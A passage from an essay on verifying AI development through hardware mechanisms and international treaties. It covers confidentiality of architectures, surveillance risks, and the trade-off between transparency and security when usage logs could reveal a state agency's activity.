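Monfared and colleagues nevertheless say that monitoring must not leak architectures, training data or application logic. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also calls for protecting chip owners' intellectual property. It adds that careless designs could give governments a new means of surveillance, so rules would have to limit who can see the information and what they may do with it. These requirements are reasonable for a system meant to cover every developer, because its designers cannot know in advance whose architecture will be valuable.

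Between states, security matters more than commercial value. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately plan for a difficult case in which a treaty has to cover secret AI work by armed forces and intelligence agencies. They describe a trade-off between transparency and security, because the openness that proves compliance may also make a state less safe.

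For an agency, the dimensions of a model may be less sensitive than the record of its use. Even a log too coarse to show individual layers would reveal when the agency's GPUs were busy. A reader who also knew the approximate number of steps could roughly estimate how much text the model had processed. A rival could learn something about the agency's plans from a sudden increase in use during a crisis, whichever model was running. Reporting one total per month would hide the increase, but the verifier might then miss a short training run.
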